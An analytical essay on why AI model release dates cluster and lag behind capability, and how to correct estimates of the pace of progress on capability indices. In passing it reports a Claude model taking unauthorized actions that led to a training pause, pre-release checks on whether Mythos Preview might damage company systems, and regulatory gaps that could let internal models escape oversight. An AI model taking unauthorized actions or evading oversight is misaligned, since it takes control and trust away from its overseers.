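Some releases clearly bunch around companies' own conferences. OpenAI released small models for images, recorded audio and live conversation on 6 October 2025, the day of its annual developer event. At its 2023 event, on 6 November, it introduced GPT-4 Turbo and two speech models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 at its first developer conference, on 22 May 2025. That was a week after the NeurIPS deadline, so an analyst who looked only at academic calendars might have mistaken the launch for a deadline effect.

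But most of the flagship dates in the table don't coincide with such an event. Google's pattern is harder to judge. Its I/O developer conference takes place in May, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is also dated May, but it doesn't give the day. Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025 without waiting for I/O.

In China, the Lunar New Year is a more likely influence on release timing. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad, on 20 January 2025. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the holiday. Reuters called the timing unusual because most people in China were off work, and took it as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek had put on its rivals.

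Both releases also fell in the two weeks before the ICML deadline of 30 January, so the effect of the holiday cannot be distinguished from that of the conference in that year. The Lunar New Year moves from year to year, while the ICML deadline barely does, and in 2026 the holiday began on 17 February, 20 days after the deadline. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, the day before the deadline, but Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February, ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on 14 February, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve.

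Three of these four well-known releases came just before the holiday, and none of those three was close to the deadline. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the pattern makes sense because staff want to finish before they travel home and the public has free time to try a new app. The 2027 holiday begins on 6 February, only 15 days after ICML's deadline, so the effects of the two dates will be harder to tell apart.

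Financial calendars could also affect release dates. On 22 September 2026, The Straits Times reported that Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public within a few weeks, while OpenAI had delayed its own offering until 2027. A company about to sell shares has a reason to show investors new products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days. A year earlier, it took 56 days to release the same three sizes of its 4.5 models.

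OpenAI had no offering coming up, but it also released models quickly, launching GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Sol within 26 days that September. Anthropic's offering therefore can't be the only explanation for its pace, though it may have contributed.

For publicly traded companies, quarterly results are the obvious dates to check. *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, teases Gemini 4*, a 2026 collection of headlines, includes a Reuters story about Gemini delays and spending worries before Alphabet's results. Google, which Alphabet owns, released three models that day, 21 July, and hinted at Gemini 4. One case can't show whether Google chose the date to have good news before the results or released a late product once it was ready.

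### A model of clustered announcements

Economists have studied why companies' announcements cluster even when nobody sets a common date. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a manager who may have private information about a company's value and wants a high share price. The manager can reveal the information truthfully or keep quiet, and investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

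A simplified example shows what triggers disclosure. Suppose a company is worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that its manager knows the value. Let *P* be the share price if the manager says nothing. A manager who knows that the value is above *P* reveals it, and one who knows that it is below *P* keeps quiet. Investors understand this, so *P* has to equal the average value of the silent companies:

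*P = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (P/100) × (P/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (P/100)]*

The first term in the numerator covers managers who know nothing, whose companies are worth 50 on average. The second covers managers hiding a value below *P*. The solution is *P* = 41.4. Silence lowers a company's price because investors suspect bad news, but it doesn't lower the price to zero.

Now bad news about the whole industry arrives, and investors learn that the company cannot be worth more than 60. By the same calculation, the company's share price if it stays silent falls to 24.9. A manager who was hiding a value between 24.9 and 41.4 can now raise the share price by revealing it, so 40% of those who were hiding something disclose at once. If investors instead learn from good news that the value is at least 30, the share price under silence rises to about 61, and everyone who was hiding a value below 41.4 keeps quiet.

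The news causes a cluster only because managers had an earlier chance to disclose. If they could disclose only after the news, 59% of informed managers would do so whether the news was good or bad, because their companies' likely values would move with the price of a company that stays silent. When managers can disclose earlier, those with good information have already done so by the time the news arrives. The rest have mediocre or poor information, and bad news prompts those with mediocre information to disclose it. In the full model, managers also look ahead, and some hold back in the hope that good news will let them stay silent at a higher price.

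For AI companies, the private information could be the quality of an unreleased model, and the news could be a rival's launch. If the rival's model is impressive, customers and investors may assume that a silent company has fallen behind. A company with a decent but unexceptional model would then gain by releasing it immediately, even if it had planned to keep improving it. That would explain why a second launch sometimes follows the first within hours, and it also predicts that the second model will often be modest.

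Some parts of the model fit AI companies poorly. In the model, industry news lowers the value of every company, but a rival's breakthrough can also persuade investors that the whole technology is worth more. Under the model, a company with a weak product would then stay silent. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether investors care more about the field's prospects or the company's place in it.

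The economic model also treats disclosure as free and immediate, but releasing an AI model takes a lot of computing power and weeks of preparation. OpenAI, for example, spent several weeks testing GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview. A rival's launch can therefore affect when a company releases a nearly finished model, but it can't make an unfinished one ready. A hint about a future product, like Google's about Gemini 4, takes much less work, but outsiders can't check it. The economic model also assumes that share prices react at once, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were both private during all the same-day launches.

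### Races for scientific credit

AI companies also compete for scientific results, where being first brings the kind of credit academic researchers seek. In two such races, the announcements came very close together.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their systems had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after three former medallists had graded the answers. Google DeepMind followed on 21 July, with grades from the Olympiad's official coordinators.

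The reasons for the timing are unusually clear because people at both companies discussed them in public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it had waited because the Olympiad's board had asked AI companies to hold their results until experts had verified them and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an organiser had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. They disagreed about what the organisers wanted, but both said the organisers' wishes had affected the date.

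The companies announced at about the same time because of the contest's dates. The students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July, so no company could have announced a result on those problems before then, and one that waited long would have looked slow. Any two companies with capable enough systems would have announced within days of each other. Conference deadlines had nothing to do with the timing, since the NeurIPS deadline had passed two months earlier and the ICLR deadline was two months away.

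No similar event set off the second race. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. For a table with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. The determinant of a large table is easy to compute. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size.

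The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the two releases in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both releases included versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Two companies are very unlikely to finish separate proofs of a problem that old on the same day by chance. OpenAI may already have had a proof and released it once Anthropic's appeared, because it would have lost more of the credit by waiting. It may instead have found one quickly after learning that the problem could be solved, which is easier to imagine for an AI system than for a human team. Or each company may have heard that the other was close. The order of release fits all three possibilities and does not show when either company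 first had its proof.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is the one most likely to have mattered. It usually stops taking papers in early November, and its public list for the 2027 meeting showed 1,665 submissions that month. If STOC kept to its usual schedule, its deadline had passed about three weeks before the proofs came out. Its new rules also made submissions public under their authors' names, so a company that had submitted its proof there could not have kept it secret for a later announcement. The deadline is therefore a poor explanation for the release date.

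## How far a release date trails the capability

An announcement date shows when a company or research team decided to publish a result, which they may have had for months. The release lag is the time between the capability date, when the developer first had the system, and the release date. A conference deadline or a rival's launch might move an announcement by days or weeks. Release lags in AI have sometimes exceeded half a year, so they can mislead an outsider at least as much as these shifts can.

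### GPT-4

GPT-4 is the best-known example of a long lag. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it 195 to 225 days later, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). OpenAI spent six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it feared that a launch would make its rivals hurry. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would ease the race between AI developers.

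A model doesn't have a single capability date, though. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 after August and was still testing the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. But August is probably about right for the widely publicized exam results. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the exam results mainly to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after its later training on human feedback.

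The lag also misled the public about the order of events. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which then ran on a GPT-3.5 model, on 30 November 2022. Anyone who tried ChatGPT that winter and GPT-4 in March saw a large jump in less than four months, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out.

### Models that only some people can use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives unusually exact dates. During training, staff saw signs that the model would be very capable, so they spent 24 hours checking whether it was likely to damage the company's own systems before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic published its test results and announced that a small number of partners that maintain important software had access. It decided against a general release largely because the model could find and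 exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

Anthropic launched Fable 5, its first model of this class for the public, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic found modestly better than Mythos Preview at autonomous work. This advance would therefore appear under June in a list of models on general sale and under April in a list of first announcements, although Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February.

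Some capabilities remain unavailable to the public even after a model is released. When Fable 5's filters detect certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or the development of frontier AI, Anthropic's apps pass them to an older model. Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could launch sooner, which shortened the lag for most uses but left it open-ended for those the filters catch.

A company can also announce a result long before it releases the model that produced it. OpenAI announced its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That August, Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the model would not be available for months. OpenAI later announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anyone judging AI's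 mathematical ability only by the models on sale would have missed both results at first.

People outside the company sometimes affect the lag. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, which reached the general public 13 days after its preview. The lag can also vary by region. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by four American companies, which sometimes released models late in the EU and UK or not at all. An analyst should therefore use the earliest release date anywhere in the world.

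### The pauses of 2026

After the security incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for stronger security. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

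Anthropic paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on its unreleased models for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also paused cybersecurity tests of those models. In April, before the incidents, it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month while staff repaired faulty ones.

A pause in training delays the capability and usually the release too, so if releases then slow down, progress has also slowed. Pausing the tests of a finished model, or holding the model back, delays only its release.

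OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a mixture of these cases. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI had concluded this only the night before, so the public learned of the possible ability almost immediately. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying customers would get it within days. But OpenAI had also paused some of its work on Astra during August, so part of the delay in access was due to unfinished development.

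A reader could hardly detect the pauses from the release dates alone. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after OpenAI's previous flagship, a shorter gap than most between the company's flagships since April 2025. Anthropic took 84 days to follow Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, its longest gap since the spring of 2025, but the export-control order had also disrupted its summer. The pauses in training may have a larger effect on models that were due later.

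### Research held back

Companies also delay papers for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

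We can't tell from such a policy alone how many papers it delayed. But even if researchers kept working at the same speed, a new six-month embargo would temporarily lower the number of papers published, just as shortening the wait before publication temporarily raises it.

Companies sometimes publish a result but keep the method secret. The GPT-4 report gave the model's test scores but not its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons.

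Rivals may discover the same thing and also keep it secret. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. If Buck is right, part of what made the spring of 2022 look so eventful was already known inside rival companies.

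### What a changing lag does to the measured pace

Suppose a company finishes a model that scores 100 on a capability index on 1 January and one that scores 106 on 1 July. It gains 6 points in six months, or 12 points a year. Outsiders see only the release dates, and the table shows what they would conclude if the first model came out four months after it was finished.

| Lag for the second model | First release | Second release | Time between releases | Apparent pace |
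|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months (constant) | 1 May | 1 November | Six months | 12 points a year |
| Two months (shrinking) | 1 May | 1 September | Four months | 18 points a year |
| Six months (growing) | 1 May | 1 January | Eight months | 9 points a year |

A constant lag makes outsiders' information old but leaves the measured pace correct. A shrinking lag makes progress look faster than it is, because the releases are closer together than the capability dates. A growing lag makes it look slower. In general,

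*apparent pace = true pace × (1 − change in lag / time between releases)*

The change in lag is negative when the lag shrinks. The distortion lasts only while the lag is changing, and it matters less over longer periods. If the lag fell by the same two months over three years of progress, outsiders would measure 12.7 points a year instead of 18. The distortion is therefore most likely to mislead someone comparing two recent models.

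A shrinking lag can also create a burst of releases. If a company that usually waits six months decides to wait only one month, the models it finished between one and six months ago can all come out at once.

### Which way lags have moved

Nobody has published a complete record of release lags, but a few cases have usable dates. The table includes o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Buck traces to an internal project called Q*.

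| Model | Earliest documented date | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: training finished | 14 March 2023, to the public | 195 to 225 days |
| o1 | November 2023: Q* already existed | September 2024, to the public | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026: wide internal use began | 7 April 2026, to partners | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August 2026: OpenAI had test results | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations first | At least 28 days |

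The lags in 2026 look much shorter, but they are measured from different starting points. Staff normally begin using a model some time after pre-training ends, so measuring GPT-4 from the end of training and Mythos Preview from its first wide use exaggerates the drop in lag. The lag for Astra is a minimum because it is counted from when OpenAI had its test results, and the model existed before then.

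Buck also thinks lags have shrunk, because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. Buck guesses that working inside an AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer. The estimate is informal and covers safety work and training methods as well as unreleased models.

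GPT-4 and Mythos Preview came out 1,120 days apart, but their capability dates were between 1,273 and 1,303 days apart. If the lags in the table were comparable, dividing the improvement by the time between releases would overstate the yearly pace by about 14 to 16%. The true error is probably smaller because the lags are measured from different starting points.

Since the July incidents, however, both companies have been giving some models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If this continues, the public will wait longer for the best models, and anyone who counts only general releases will underestimate the pace of progress.

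Lags could also grow if one company gets far ahead. Buck argues that a company whose AI systems were speeding up its own research would feel less pressure to release them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal and 4 expected a public release. One participant suggested that a company might never release its best model and instead use it to train cheaper ones for sale. Outsiders would then see a series of ordinary products while the hidden model improved much faster.

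### What companies would have to disclose

To show how lags are changing, companies would have to publish the same four dates for every model: when pre-training ended, when staff began using the model widely, when outside testers got it and when the public did. They would also have to publish the model's score on a capability index at each stage. Otherwise outsiders could not tell whether a company had spent the time improving the model or had held back a finished one.

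Some of this information is public, but patchy. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that companies appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected public information on how long outside testers had models before release. These testing periods give a minimum lag, since a model has to exist before anyone can test it. But many companies don't disclose how long testing lasted, and miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and checked only some of the entries.

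New laws meant to control risk could also help date capabilities. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require reports on the risks of internal use. Buck notes that California's reports go to a state office every three months. Those reports could date a capability fairly well if they included test scores and the state published them. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that some internal systems could escape oversight because of ambiguities in the scope of American and European rules.

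The disclosures would also have to cover models that companies never release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. These models have no release date, so any average of past lags leaves them out. This makes the average too low, and the error is largest when companies are holding back the most.

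## How to correct an estimate of the pace of progress

Outsiders can't date the models that companies never release, but they can improve an estimate of the pace of progress with several corrections, each of which can fail. They can measure capability instead of counting announcements, use only models that set a new high, cover a long period, and compare the same season across years. They should also allow for the chance that a company could have released a model some weeks earlier or later.

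### Measure capability instead of counting announcements

Scores on a single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) are little use for tracking progress over several years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so people can compare models released at different times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new scores come in.

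The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. It can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

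Epoch AI's scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It uses release dates only to plot the scores over time, not to calculate them, so launching a model early moves it to the left on the chart without changing its score.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses a different measure. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's chart also places each model at its release date, as foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. According to Epoch AI, a gain of about 5 points on the Epoch index corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon when the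 index began.

The April 2022 burst looks much less dramatic on an index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extends the scores back to December 2021. The burst's two large language models, PaLM and Chinchilla, scored 114.6 and 111.0. Neither set a new high, because GPT-3.5, which the table dates to 15 March 2022, scored 118.6. GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later, so the record rose by about 7 points in the year after the burst, slightly less than the average of 8.3 points a year up to early 2024.

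These early scores are very uncertain. The 90% interval for PaLM runs from 98.9 to 118.8, and GPT-3.5's score may come from a later version than the date suggests. Still, there is no sign in them that a faster period began that spring.

The index also leaves out most of what impressed people at the time. It has no scores for DALL-E 2, SayCan or *Socratic Models*, three of the four works Not Relevant cited. Readers need other evidence to judge an argument about what happens when researchers combine images, language and robots.

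Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Measuring speed requires a scale on which every point is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale, and that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much.

METR's time horizon, measured in hours, grows by more each year than the year before, so progress seems to accelerate, but the logarithm of the same numbers rises in nearly a straight line. Epoch AI intends equal gains on its index to be equally impressive, but claims only that this is true in theory. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions the use of a single scale and splits ability into four skills.

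An index is still useful despite Lewis's objection, because a ranking measures capability better than a count of announcements does. But the objection is a reason to check any apparent acceleration on a second measure.

### Use only models that set a new high

In the nine weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, at least 20 other models in Epoch AI's table of scores came out, five of them in the July burst. None of the 20 beat Fable 5's score of 162.5. Judged by launches, the summer was very busy, but no model broke the record until GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

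Most launches are of cheaper models or models from companies that are catching up, so Epoch AI fits its trend only to models that had the highest score when they came out. Thirteen models met this condition between September 2024 and June 2026, and their trend line rises by 14 points a year.

A model is more likely to set a record if its score is too high by chance, so a list of records contains more overestimates than underestimates. The list can also change later, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Epoch AI had put GPT-5.6 Sol first, Fable 5 second on 161 and Opus 5 third on 159. In the data of 1 September, Sol was behind both, with 161.1 against 162.5 for Fable 5 and 161.6 for Opus 5, and no longer counted as a record.

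Records also don't reflect price. On another set of tests, Opus 5 scored nearly as high as Fable 5 and cost about a quarter less per task. That saving matters a lot to buyers but doesn't change the record.

More frequent releases can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't, even in a list of records. Suppose a company improves its models by 12 points a year and releases one every six months. Its best public model is three months old on average, so it is 3 points behind the company's real ability. If the company starts releasing every two months, the average gap drops to 1 point. The public record gains an extra 2 points during the change, although the company's models are improving at the same rate.

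This has probably happened to some extent. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. One remedy is to draw a straight line from each record to the next, instead of treating the old record as the state of the art until a new model replaces it.

### Lengthen the window

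Bringing one release forward distorts the measured pace in the same way as a shrinking release lag. Suppose capability rises by *G* points between two releases that would normally have come out a time *W* apart, and the company brings the second one forward by *d*:

*measured rate = G / (W − d) = (G / W) × W / (W − d)*

The measured rate is therefore too high by a factor of *W/(W − d)*. The factor is the same if the second release was on time and the first was late by *d*.

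| Normal time between the releases | Error if the second comes a month early |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% too high |
| 6 months | 20% too high |
| 1 year | 9% too high |
| 2 years | 4% too high |

Very short windows give absurd rates. PaLM scored 3.7 points more than Chinchilla, which had come out six days earlier. That is a rate of 224 points a year, about 27 times the average for the period.

A long window rarely gives a false alarm, but it is slow to show a real change. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year three months ago, the average over the past two years would have risen only to 15.75.

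### Compare like seasons

Some months may be busy for AI announcements every year, as they are for research papers. Measuring progress from one November to the next, instead of from September to November, puts both ends of the window in the same season.

Comparing a few weeks with the same weeks a year earlier works much less well for frontier models, because they set so few records. The record on the Epoch index rose by only 0.3 points between 3 September and 9 November 2025, and by 5 points between the same dates in 2026. But Gemini 3 Pro came out nine days after the 2025 window ended, and extending that window to include it raises the 2025 gain to 3.1 points. The 2026 gain is then less than twice the 2025 gain, instead of about 17 times as large.

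### Carry the uncertainty in the dates into the estimate

Published release dates can disagree. Epoch AI's two tables give different dates for the same version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March and 9 April 2025. The September table dates a version of GPT-4 Turbo to 25 January 2024, although that version is labelled November 2023, the month OpenAI introduced the model.

It is much harder to know when a model would normally have come out. In August 2026, FutureSearch (2026) forecast a median release date of 15 June 2027 for Google's Gemini 4. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, eight months before the median date and five months before the date by which the forecast gave only a 10% chance of release.

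A simulation can carry this uncertainty into the estimate:

1. For each record, write down the range of dates on which the company could plausibly have released the model.
2. Draw a random date from each range, and a random score from each model's margin of error.
3. Calculate the pace from these dates and scores.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

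Epoch AI already does something similar for the scores, refitting its trend 500 times, but it treats the dates as exact.

When the estimate uses only two models, a formula gives a rough answer:

*(margin of the rate / rate)² ≈ (margin of the gain / gain)² + (margin of the time / time)²*

Past records suggest a margin of error for the dates. The scores of the 13 record models typically differed from Epoch AI's trend line by 1.2 points, or about 30 days of progress at the trend rate. Part of that difference comes from the scores rather than the dates, so 30 days is a fairly generous allowance for timing. This gives a 90% margin of about seven weeks for one date, or ten weeks for the time between two dates.

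The record rose by 31.3 points in the 692 days from o1, in December 2024, to Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026, or 16.5 points a year. Uncertainty in the timing adds a margin of error of about 10%. Uncertainty in the scores adds about 11%, if Fable 5.2's score is as uncertain as Fable 5's was. Added in quadrature, the two give a margin of about 15%, or a range of 14 to 19 points a year.

The calculation assumes that each release is early or late independently of the others. If a government order delays several companies at once, or if release lags shrink across the industry, the errors are all in the same direction, and the true range is wider than the calculated one.

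### The autumn of 2026

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Astra came out on 3 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A gain of 5 points in 67 days is a rate of about 27 points a year, nearly twice the trend of 14.

At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain should take 130 days. For timing alone to explain the difference, the two releases would have to have come out 63 days closer together than normal.

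Astra may have been late and Fable 5.2 early. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in August. Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public later in November, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described the launch as just the momentum the company would have wanted. If Astra was two weeks late and Fable 5.2 a month early, the normal gap would have been 111 days and the pace about 16 points a year. Both shifts are guesses, but neither is unreasonably large.

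The next launch makes this explanation harder to believe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that the two models roughly tied. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 until the spring, the record would still have reached about 174, only eight days later than it did, at a pace of 24 points a year. For the explanation to hold, OpenAI would also have had to bring its launch forward by nearly two months, and eight days' notice of a rival's model is not enough for that.

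Starting from Astra also makes the timing explanation look stronger than it is, because Astra was itself ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's forecast for Astra's release date, based on data collected two days earlier, was 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Its forecast for 9 November was about 167.9, with an upper limit of 173.9. Astra was well within its forecast range, while Fable 5.2 was right at the top. On the trend line, the record would not have reached 174 until mid-April 2027, so timing would have to explain about five months, not two.

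The next table measures the pace up to Fable 5.2 from four earlier records.

| Starting model | Release date | Gain in points | Days | Points a year | Points a year if Fable 5.2 had come 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 5.0 | 67 | 27 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 11.5 | 153 | 27 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 20.9 | 356 | 21 | 20 |
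| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 31.3 | 692 | 17 | 16 |

A 30-day shift lowers the pace in the first row by a third but barely changes it in the last two. The Gemini 3 Pro row is probably the most useful because it covers almost a full year, from one November to the next. Its pace is still about 20 points a year after the adjustment.

Uncertainty in the scores is a larger problem than uncertainty in the dates. In the September data, Fable 5's 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3.2 points either way. If the two autumn models have similar margins and their errors are independent, the 5-point gain between them has a margin of 4.5 points either way. The pace could then be from about 3 to 52 points a year, before allowing for uncertainty in the dates.

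That range is probably too wide. Epoch AI measures every model relative to two fixed points, at 130 and 150, so an error in how far the scale stretches above 150 would shift both models' scores in the same direction, and much of it would cancel in the difference. The tie with GPT-6.2 Astra also makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's score was a fluke. But a stretched scale would affect the comparison with older models, whose scores in the table come from the September edition of the index.

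Results on individual tests are also less tidy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore did no better on that test than GPT-6 Astra, the model whose record it had broken, although Fable 5.2's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

Timing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the autumn gain, but 27 points a year is a poor estimate of the pace. Over the longer windows, the pace appears to be between 16 and 21 points a year.

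### Testing for a real change of speed

To decide whether progress has changed speed, Epoch AI compares a straight line with a line that bends. For *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it took the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The date that left the smallest errors was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

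A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the researchers also compared them using the BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored 47.0 and the straight line 50.4, where lower is better. When they resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line came out ahead in about 80% of the samples. But the 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the one for the speed-up from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

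The timing formula shows how much of this speed-up could come from release dates. The last record in the data came out about 19 months after the bend. The same gain would have taken 36 months at the old pace, so changes in release timing would have to account for about 17 months to explain the whole speed-up. If release lags had shrunk by five months in that time, the corrected pace would still be about 12 points a year. But if the true speed-up was only 1.3 times, at the low end of the interval, a shift of six months would explain all of it.

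Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to the early part of the data. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more AI model to the early data and repeated the process. One of their four ways of preparing the data drew lines between records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

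Progress had sped up on three of the four measures of capability tested: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. In an update with data to September 2026, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the rest by 6.

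The fourth measure, based on the programming tasks in WeirdML V2, had not sped up. Models get five attempts at each task and no outside tools, unlike in the work companies have trained recent models to do. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models on them. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

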